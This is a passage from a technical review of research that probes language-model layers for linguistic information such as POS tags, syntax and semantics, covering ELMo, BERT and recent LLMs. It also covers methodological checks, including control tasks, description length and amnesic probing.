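|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, left to right | 92.0 | 91.9 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Four layers, bidirectional | 93.3 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| Three layers, left to right | 92.5 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
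| Two layers, left to right | 92.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 | 88.7 |

Belinkov and colleagues concluded that higher layers seem necessary for learning even fairly simple word meaning. The two-layer encoder makes this doubtful, because its first layer gives better semantic tags than the fourth layer of the deeper encoder (88.5% against 88.2%). Access to the words on the right also matters much more than depth. It adds 3.5 points at layer 1, while three further layers add 0.4 in the left-to-right encoder. Higher layers do give better semantic tags in every version, but it would be wrong to call layer 4 "the semantic layer".

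### Three architectures compared by Peters et al. (2018)

Peters and colleagues asked whether different kinds of network arrange linguistic information in the same order across their layers. An LSTM has to compress everything it has processed into its current state, whereas a transformer or a convolutional network can draw directly on earlier words and so might distribute information differently. If all three showed the same order, language modelling would be a more likely cause than the design of any one network.

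The four biLMs (two LSTMs, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network) were all trained on the same corpus of about a billion words. They also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Information from a lower layer can therefore pass upwards with little change, so large differences between neighbouring layers would be surprising.

Before examining single layers, Peters and colleagues checked that the networks were about equally useful. In existing systems for four tasks, they replaced GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors that ignore context, with the ELMo average of each biLM. The tasks were inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), semantic role labeling (identifying who did what to whom), parsing (finding the phrases of a sentence) and finding names.

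| Word vectors | Inference (accuracy, %) | Semantic roles (F1) | Parsing (F1) | Names (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.0 | 81.4 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 79.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
| Four-layer LSTM | 80.1 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| Transformer | 79.4 | 84.1 | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| Gated convolution | 78.3 | 84.1 | 92.9 | 91.2 |

F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of correct answers found, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every biLM beats GloVe on every task. The LSTMs score highest, but usually beat the transformer by less than a point.

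#### Vectors for phrases

POS tags belong to single words, whereas phrase structure belongs to spans, or sequences of consecutive words. Peters and colleagues noticed that in the bottom layer of the four-layer LSTM, words in the same phrase, such as "the new international space station", had similar vectors, and that the vectors changed abruptly at phrase boundaries. The two ends of a span should then be enough to tell whether it is a phrase. For a span from word $a$ to word $b$, they defined the layer-$i$ vector as

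$$s_{(a,b),i} = [\,h_{a,i};\; h_{b,i};\; h_{a,i} \odot h_{b,i};\; h_{a,i} - h_{b,i}\,]$$

The semicolons mean that the vectors are joined end to end, so the result has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 numbers. The entry-by-entry product and the difference let a linear classifier use some relations between the two end words as well as each word separately.

#### Three tests of each layer

The first test was POS tagging with a linear probe on *Wall Street Journal* text. Accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 97.4% and peaked at layer 1 of the four-layer LSTM, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network. The peak comes early in every architecture, but the scores are too close for the exact layer to mean much.

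For phrase structure, a linear classifier labelled every possible span of a sentence independently, for example as a noun phrase or as no phrase. An optimisation step then selected spans that formed a tree. The best layer of each network reached an F1 of nearly 80. GloVe vectors reached only 18.1 with the same method, so the identity of the words at the ends of a span explains little of the result. The best layer for phrases was always the same as the best layer for POS tags or higher in the network.

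The third test concerned pronouns and used no trained classifier. Take the sentence "The teachers told the parents that they had won a prize." The method has to find the noun that "they" refers to, in four steps:

1. Find the smallest phrase of more than one word that contains the pronoun, here "they had won a prize".
2. Average the hidden states of that phrase and subtract the average from the state of "they". This removes some of the similarity that "they" has with its immediate neighbours.
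3. List the earlier nouns that agree with the pronoun in number, here "teachers" and "parents".
4. Choose the noun whose hidden state has the highest cosine similarity to the adjusted state, which means that the two vectors point in the most similar direction.

Peters and colleagues applied this to 904 sentences. The best layers found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases. Choosing the first noun with the right grammatical number succeeded in 47% and choosing the closest one in 41%, while a dedicated coreference system of the time reached 64%. Without the requirement of number agreement, the simple baselines lost 12 to 14 points but the biLMs lost only 2 or 3, so the similarity between states already reflected much of the agreement in number.

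Pronoun accuracy was highest near the top of every network. Because no probe was trained for this task, a powerful classifier cannot explain the result. But the different method also makes comparison with the other two tests less direct. The pronoun test depends on the similarity of whole vectors, while a linear probe can find information in a few directions that hardly affect that similarity. A lower layer could therefore contain the link between "they" and "teachers" in a form that a trained probe would detect and this test would miss.

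#### Learned weights and whole tasks

The ELMo weights from the larger systems show a less consistent pattern than the three tests. For parsing, the largest weights fell at or near the layers where the linear span classifier did best. For inference and named entity recognition, the transformer's weights fell mostly on layers 0 and 1. Inference depends heavily on meaning, so its weights should be larger near the top if lower layers simply encode form and higher layers encode meaning. However, the inference system has its own recurrent layers and may use them to build the context it needs from lower-level input.

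The largest weight was never on the top layer. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the language model's training task, predicting the next or previous word, which makes the top layer's states more specialised for that task and less useful for others. Their weights for semantic roles can't be used to compare layers, because the researchers had to regularise these weights so strongly that they stayed almost equal.

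#### Meaning at layer 0

Peters and colleagues also claim that layer 0 represents only morphology, with little meaning. They tested this with syntactic and semantic word analogies. An example of a syntactic analogy is finding the word that relates to "goat" as "birds" relates to "bird", and an example of a semantic one is finding the country that relates to Oslo as Greece relates to Athens. They compared the biLMs with GloVe and with vectors computed only from the one-, two- and three-letter sequences in each word.

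| Word vectors | Syntactic analogies (%) | Semantic analogies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Letter sequences | 72.3 | 0.5 |
| Four-layer LSTM, layer 0 | 74.2 | 11.5 |
| Transformer, layer 0 | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| Gated convolution, layer 0 | 83.6 | 26.3 |

The figures fit the claim reasonably well for the LSTM but not for the transformer, whose layer 0 solves almost half of the semantic analogies. Almost none of these can be solved from letter sequences alone, so layer 0 must have learned facts about particular words, such as which country Oslo belongs to. A network that computes vectors from letters can still memorise the spelling of a familiar name and assign it a meaning.

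The table supports the weaker claim that, in all three biLMs, layer 0 does better on form than on meaning and contains less information about meaning than GloVe. The size of the gap with GloVe depends strongly on the architecture. So although Peters and colleagues found a common order in the higher layers, the three models don't share the same balance of form and meaning at layer 0.

### The pipeline claim for BERT

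Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program assigned POS tags, a second used the tags to parse the sentence, and further programs identified semantic roles and resolved pronouns. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow the same sequence: POS tags, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, then coreference. They also traced individual sentences and found that the order doesn't always hold, and that BERT can revise an earlier low-level decision using information from higher layers.

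The evidence in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* comes from eight tasks and two measures. One uses ELMo-style weights. A probe for task $\tau$ receives a weighted average of all the layers of BERT, and the "centre of gravity" is the average layer number under the learned weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

The other measure trains a series of probes. The probe numbered $\ell$ receives layers 0 to $\ell$, so each has access to one more layer than the probe before it. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}_\tau^{(\ell)} - \mathrm{Score}_\tau^{(\ell-1)}$, and the "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

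$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

The English-to-Arabic scores above illustrate this formula, although they come from single layers instead of accumulated ones. For POS tags, the gains at layers 1 to 4 are 4.4, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an expected layer of 1.00. For semantic tags, the gains are 6.0, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 1.28. The later expected layer for semantic tags is consistent with a pipeline, but layer 1 provides by far the largest gain for both kinds of tag.

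#### Late or spread out?

This is the core of the objection in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022). They re-examined the published results and found that the largest gain from a single layer came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. The version of BERT they considered has 24 layers, so a task whose gains were spread evenly over all of them would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though no part of the network specialised in it. A high expected layer can therefore mean that a task depends on many layers rather than on late ones.

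Niu and colleagues supported this with correlations. The expected layer correlates very strongly with the traditional order of the tasks ($r = 0.933$), but so does the evenness of the gains, with later tasks having more evenly distributed gains. The centre of gravity for the same eight tasks correlates only weakly with the order, and the correlation is not significant ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$).

They also reanalysed a 2019 study by Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah, who had concluded that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The best layers of the 12-layer BERT in that study were:

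| Type of task | Best layer for each task |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3; which words occur 4 |
| Syntactic | depth of the syntax tree 6; top-level phrases 7; two neighbouring words swapped 9 |
| Semantic | number of the subject 6; number of the object 7; tense 9; two clauses swapped 9; one word replaced 12 |

Only the surface tasks are distinct from the others. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, is 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 for the syntactic and semantic tasks alone. For tense, accuracy differs by just 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11. The labels are also a problem, since tense and number are arguably matters of grammar. Moving them to the syntactic group would change the supposed order without changing any measurement. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) examines a related effect, how the linguistic theory behind the labels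 influences the results of layer probing.

Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for each word position and each layer. These weights can differ between sentences. They trained the probe with 20 random seeds. Its layer weights again separated surface tasks from the rest ($\tau = 0.503$ for all ten tasks) but hardly separated syntax from semantics (0.134). The weights also varied with the seed. For the swapped-word task, the position of the layer with the largest weight had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. BERT was the same in both runs, so this difference came entirely from the probe.

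Averages over a whole dataset seem more stable. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied learned layer weights to a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. Two datasets gave consistent results for POS tagging and dependency parsing. The weights fell in the final layers of both models, as in the biLMs, but they peaked earlier in the multilingual model.

The order that Tenney and colleagues measured remains despite the objection. Probes for semantic roles and coreference keep improving as upper layers are added, after probes for POS tags have largely stopped improving. But the objection undermines the idea of a pipeline in which syntax finishes before semantics begins. Niu and colleagues point out that the same data would fit a network that processes surface form, syntax and meaning in parallel throughout, with meaning spread most evenly across the layers.

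### What holds in newer models

Most of this evidence still comes from BERT. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the individual results. Of the 56 probing studies that compared layers, most found the best syntactic scores in the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues add that these studies usually describe the encoding of syntax there as "stronger, rather than exclusive", and that the border between middle and upper layers is partly subjective. The review covers only syntax, so it can't show whether meaning is encoded in later layers than syntax. Studies of newer models address that question and several of the older claims separately.

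#### Word structure stays, word identity weakens

The idea that word structure belongs to the lower layers has not held up. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to open models with about eight billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They separated inflection from lexeme, which POS tags partly mix together. In "walked", the inflection is the past tense and the lexeme is the dictionary word "walk".

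In English, linear probes predicted inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at all depths. Accuracy was above 90% at most depths in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and mostly between 80% and 90% in Turkish. The scores were 40 to 60 points higher than those of probes trained on random labels, so memorising individual words can't explain them. The small drop that Belinkov and colleagues found between two LSTM layers was therefore not the start of a general decline.

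Accuracy for the lexeme, by contrast, started between 80% and 100% in English and fell with depth, most sharply in encoder models such as BERT. In Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%. This fits the idea that layers gradually replace information about the word itself with information about its context. But Li and Subramani caution that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so the harder task may account for part of the gap. The lexeme probes also did barely better than probes trained on random labels, which suggests that they mostly recognised familiar word forms.

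Measurements without probes give similar results. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences, corrected for the similarity of randomly chosen words. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, this value fell from lower to higher layers. The vectors of words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied most across contexts, although these words have few distinct meanings. The upper layers therefore encode much more about a word's context than just which of its dictionary senses applies.

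The loss of word identity isn't steady, however. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the exact input token (a word or part of a word) from each layer of recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was highest in the first layers and lowest around the middle. It then partly recovered before falling again near the end, so these models don't follow a single progression from form in the lower layers to meaning in the upper ones.

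#### Small phrases before whole clauses

The order from local to longer-range structure has more support, at least in BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) distinguishes the small parts of a sentence from its overall frame. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small parts are the phrases "the concert" and "a major stir", and the frame consists of the links from "caused" to the words that depend directly on it.

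The method trains a linear map of the hidden states so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the syntax tree. A tree built from these distances shows which links can be recovered from the hidden states. Repeating this with more and more layers gives an expected layer for each part of the tree. In both the 12-layer and the 24-layer BERT, the frame had a higher expected layer than the phrases in all four sentence types tested.

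Niu and colleagues' objection applies here too, because gains for the frame could be spread across more layers rather than occur in later ones. But this comparison is fairer than one between POS tags and coreference because it uses the same sentences, the same probe and the same kind of label. Its result also agrees with the biLM results, where the best layer for phrases was never below the best layer for POS tags.

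#### Syntax and meaning overlap

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) ran the most direct recent test for syntax and semantics in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They studied DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. In their main experiment, which did not require training a probe, they compared about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of POS tags but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each sentence with a paraphrase that kept its meaning but could change its structure.

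For each kind of pair, they measured whether the two sets of sentences had the same neighbours in the space of hidden states. The measure is 1 if each sentence's nearest neighbour is the same in both sets and 0 if the sets are unrelated. With the states of the last six tokens concatenated, sentences with matching syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again in the last.

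Acevedo and colleagues describe this as partial support for the pipeline. Meaning emerges later than syntax, but syntax doesn't fade once meaning appears. Their definition of syntax also favours the early layers. Two sentences match if their words have the same POS tags in the same order, and POS tags are easy to predict from almost any layer. The experiment doesn't compare different tree structures with the same tags, so it can't show when the model builds those structures.

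They then tried to remove syntax or meaning from a sentence's vector $x$. For syntax, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same tag sequence. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of translations into six languages. Given such an average $c$, they removed the part of $x$ that points in its direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{|c|^2}\, c$$

To test the result, they used a linear probe to predict the sentence's tag sequence and ran a search to check whether the correct paraphrase was among the three closest. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers.

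| Removed from the vector | Tag sequence (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Syntax | 10 | 90 |

Removing meaning does not harm the tag sequence, while removing syntax almost destroys it, so meaning and syntax are at least partly separate within the same layers. The effect of removing syntax on meaning depends on the measure. By the neighbour measure, it makes paraphrases less similar, and Acevedo and colleagues conclude from this that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning. But removing syntax slightly improves the search for paraphrases, so this asymmetry is less certain than the separation, which is well supported.

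Measures of meaning don't peak in the middle layers of every model either. In the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested, several measures of sentence meaning dipped at around 40% to 60% of the depth and recovered later, while reranking performance stayed nearly constant. Their tests were harder than ordinary paraphrase pairs because they included sentences that share many words but differ in meaning. Acevedo and colleagues found a similar dip in Gemma 3 12B after an early rise, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of model.

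#### Layer positions do not transfer

Differences between kinds of model also limit any rule about a particular depth. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured how the main directions of the hidden states turn from layer to layer in 31 models. On a scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the sharpest turn came on average at 0.56 in encoder models trained to produce text embeddings, 0.78 in ordinary large language models, and 0.89 in embedding models built from large language models. These turns don't show which linguistic properties are changing, but the differences in their depth make it unlikely that the middle layers have the same function in BERT and in a current language model.

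## Checking what a probe's accuracy shows

Many of the layer comparisons above depend on differences of a point or less between probes that all score around 90%. A probe can reach such a score with little help from what the network learned about language, either by recognising the word or by memorising labels from its own training data. Researchers have developed several checks for these possibilities.

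### Baselines

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a tagger can do well without any context. The most-frequent-tag baseline measures how well. For words absent from the training data, it uses the most common tag overall. Belinkov and colleagues compared this baseline with their four-layer English translation encoders, static word vectors trained on the same English text, and a network trained directly to produce tags. The encoder figures are averages over five target languages.

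| Method | POS (%) | Semantic tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 87.1 | 81.1 |
| Translation encoder, layer 0 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Most frequent tag | 91.95 | 82.0 |
| Translation encoder, layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Translation encoder, layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Directly trained tagger | 95.6 | 91.4 |

On POS tags, the encoder barely matches the baseline at layer 1 and falls just below it at layers 2 to 4. On semantic tags, layer 4 scores 6.2 points above the baseline, about two thirds of the way to the directly trained tagger's score. The semantic score is therefore good evidence that the states carry information about context, but the POS score is not. POS results looked stronger in earlier studies, including the 2017 paper on morphology, because those studies used a weaker baseline that gives every word the same tag.

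The POS result doesn't mean that the encoder ignores context, however, because the same probe's accuracy rises from 87.9% at layer 0 to 92.0% at layer 1. The layer 0 score is four points below the most-frequent-tag baseline, so the probe doesn't make full use of word identity even where the vector contains nothing else. Comparing a layer with layer 0 shows what the network's processing adds, while comparing it with the baseline shows whether the probe does better than a simple word list.

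The directly trained tagger is a useful upper reference point, but a probe can score higher. Belinkov et al. call the tagger an upper bound, yet their bidirectional encoders beat it on semantic tags, with an average accuracy of 91.9%. This may be because the translation systems were trained on two million sentences and the tagger on only about 42,500.

### Untrained encoders

Beating the word-level baselines shows that a state contains context, but even an untrained LSTM with random weights combines each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use the mixture. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that untrained LSTMs gave almost the same POS accuracy as trained ones, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The trained networks gave clearly higher accuracy only when Zhang and Bowman reduced the probe's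 training data.

The size of the effect depends on the property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) kept ELMo's trained word vectors at layer 0 and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are some of the accuracies they measured:

| Property | Layer 0 (%) | Untrained layer 1 (%) | Trained layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POS tags | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
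| Grammatical relations | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Phrase types | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 |

For POS tags, the untrained layer provides 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the trained layer gains over layer 0. For grammatical relations, it provides 9.4 of 13.1 points. Most of the improvement on these two properties therefore needs no learning above the word vectors. For phrase types, the untrained layer provides only 1.7 of 10.5 points, so a high probe score for phrase types is much stronger evidence of what training contributes than an equally high score for POS tags.

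### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang developed a check on the probe itself. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. "Book" might always be an adverb and "the" always a plural noun. Hewitt and Liang drew the random tags from the distribution of the real ones, so that each tag stayed about as common as before. No grammatical rule can predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

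$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang calculated it for several probes on layer 1 of ELMo:

| Probe | POS (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

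For the linear probe, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. Adding 1,000 hidden units raises POS accuracy by only 0.1 points but accuracy on random labels by 21.6, so the small gain on real tags may reflect a greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units improves selectivity with almost no loss of POS accuracy, but dropout, the usual safeguard, doesn't improve it. The probes in Belinkov et al. (2017) had 500 hidden units and dropout, so their selectivity was probably low, although a linear probe showed similar trends.

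#### A disagreement about layers

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. With a linear probe, POS accuracy is 97.2% on ELMo's layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2, but selectivity is higher on layer 2 (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may have higher accuracy because word identity, a strong clue to the tag, is easier to extract there.

This is possible, but the figures don't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Its selectivity is higher only because its probe scores six points lower than layer 1's on random labels. With the same kind of probe, accuracy on these labels is 75.7% for an untrained encoder, 71.2% for layer 1 and 65.2% for layer 2. The control task's results therefore depend on how clearly the states preserve each word, as well as on the probe.

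*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its method queries a language model with prompts instead of training a classifier on the states, and it reached 74.48% on random POS labels. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The likely flaw in the selectivity measure is its assumption that random labels have no basis in the states. Each label depends entirely on the word, and the states contain information about the word.

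Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object more broadly in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great many words. They also note that a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, which makes the task very unlike natural language. Selectivity works better as a warning that a probe is too large than as a score for a layer.

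### The information argument

Pimentel and colleagues also question what layer comparisons measure in the first place. They treat a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing a hidden state $R$ reduces uncertainty about a tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the state, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$ and has no other source of information about it. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

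$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

No layer can contain more information about a tag than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different contexts. This is plausible because exact matches are extremely unlikely between vectors with hundreds of real-valued dimensions. Under this assumption, one could in principle work out the sentence from the vector, so every contextual layer of BERT contains as much information about the tag as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore do equally well on all of these layers. Any difference between them in a real experiment must come from how easily the probe can extract the information.

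Some differences in probe accuracy can reflect how much information the states contain, not just how easily a probe can extract it. Layer 0 has no access to neighbouring words, and a left-to-right encoder has no access to later ones. When Belinkov and colleagues made their encoder bidirectional, accuracy on semantic tags at layer 1 rose by 3.5 points, and the new states could have contained more information. Access to more words can't explain their small losses in POS accuracy between layers 1 and 2, because both layers had access to the same words.

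#### Should probes be as powerful as possible?

The same framework leads to advice that contradicts Hewitt and Liang's. A probe $q$ that predicts tags with an average error of $H_q(T \mid R)$ bits gives a lower bound on the information in the states:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe with a smaller error gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. This makes sense for estimating how much information a state contains, but it doesn't help show whether the network has arranged that information in a simple form, which is what a linear probe is usually chosen to test.

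They tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages against fastText, a set of static word vectors. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the initial uncertainty about a POS tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with the fastText vector and to 0.23 bits with the BERT state, so context added only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText on POS tags in five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but by 12% at most.

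In Turkish, the probe on BERT's states did 0.13 bits worse on POS tags than the probe on fastText vectors. This could not happen with perfect probes, because a BERT state that identifies the whole context also identifies the word. With limited training data, even the best of 50 probes failed to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues take this as a reason to define ease of extraction properly, which they leave to others.

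### Description length

Voita and Titov offer such a definition. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. If the states make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. The message's length also depends on how hard the probe is to learn, so two layers with the same information can require messages of different lengths.

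Their online code works in blocks. With $K$ possible tags, the sender transmits the $n_1$ labels of the first block at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each. Both sides train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until block $S$, the last one:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \, \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

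Here $B_b$ is the set of words in block $b$, word $j$ has state $h_j$ and label $y_j$, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all blocks before $b$. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. A correct label takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and almost no bits if the probe predicts it with near certainty. Probes that need few examples to predict the labels well therefore produce short codes.

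They also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds the bits needed to correct its remaining errors. The two codes gave similar results, even though the variational code is shorter for simpler probes and the other is shorter for probes that learn from less data.

The table shows the results for ELMo with a large probe, with description length computed using the online code. Each cell gives the result for POS tags first and random labels second.

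| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the description length of the random labels is 1.7 times that of the real tags. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

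Description length also distinguishes ELMo's layers more clearly than accuracy does. POS accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%), while the code was consistently shorter for layer 1. Easy access to word identity can't fully explain the shorter code, because layer 0 has the easiest access and a much longer code. The description lengths therefore support the finding of Peters et al. (2018) that POS tags are most accessible in a low contextual layer.

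Their idea that higher layers encode meaning has less support, at least for this two-layer LSTM. With the variational code, layer 1 gave shorter codes than layer 2 for all seven properties that Voita and Titov tested, including semantic roles (228 against 272 kilobits) and coreference (50.3 against 56.8). With the online code, layer 2 did slightly better on named entities and semantic relations between nouns. Two layers are too few for a strong conclusion, especially since the top one specialises in predicting words.

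### Does the network use the information?

Description length still measures how easily an outside classifier can learn from the states, and the network may ignore what the classifier finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) address this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's states and measuring how the model's predictions change. Ablation applies similar logic to single neurons, while amnesic probing acts on directions in the whole state. For POS tags, the procedure is as follows:

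1. Train a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the tags from the states.
2. Apply a projection $P$ to each state $h$ so that $WPh = 0$, which removes every direction the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed states and repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common tag.
4. Pass the final states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the correct word.

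Any large change to the states could harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they added the true labels back to the changed states and retrained the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. These are their results for the last layer, with all the words visible in the input:

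| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Words predicted: original (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse POS tags | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with a property's importance for word prediction. A probe found the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, 26 points better than guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. For named entities, probe accuracy was only about seven points above the same kind of baseline, but removing the information lowered word prediction accuracy by almost 11 points.

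The result for phrases applies to the last layer, and BERT may have used the information earlier. When the word to predict was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries hurt predictions most in layers 5 to 7. Coarse POS tags mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes extracted them accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe scores best on a property may not be the layer where that property most affects the output.

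The effect also varied greatly between kinds of word. With the target word hidden, removing POS information from the last layer reduced BERT's accuracy on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Knowing that the hidden word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun still leaves thousands. In one case, the removal led BERT to replace "and" with "rotate".

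#### A more precise way to remove information

Using repeated classifiers to remove a property can remove far more than that property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran part of the amnesic probing study. To remove grammatical relations, the original method needed 779 projections, although BERT's states have only 768 dimensions.

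Mean projection removes only one direction per label. For nouns, this is the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of nouns. LEACE is a related method with a mathematical guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the property. The table shows word prediction accuracy, first after removing the targeted property and then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

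| Method | Grammatical relations (%) | Fine POS tags (%) | Coarse POS tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With repeated classifiers, random removal lowered accuracy more than targeted removal did for grammatical relations and fine POS tags, so those drops can't be attributed to the properties themselves. Mean projection and LEACE pass the control in all three cases. The conclusion that BERT uses POS information still holds, but the effect is much smaller. Removing coarse POS tags lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 points, instead of the 32 that Elazar and colleagues reported.

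Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries is less vulnerable to the same criticism, because removing too much information would exaggerate the harm, and they found none.

### The same checks on newer models

Using control tasks is still standard advice. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for POS tags in African languages. In the 25 models that Li and Subramani studied, linear probes were on average more selective than probes with a hidden layer, as they were for ELMo. The hidden layer's extra capacity helped more with random labels than with real ones.

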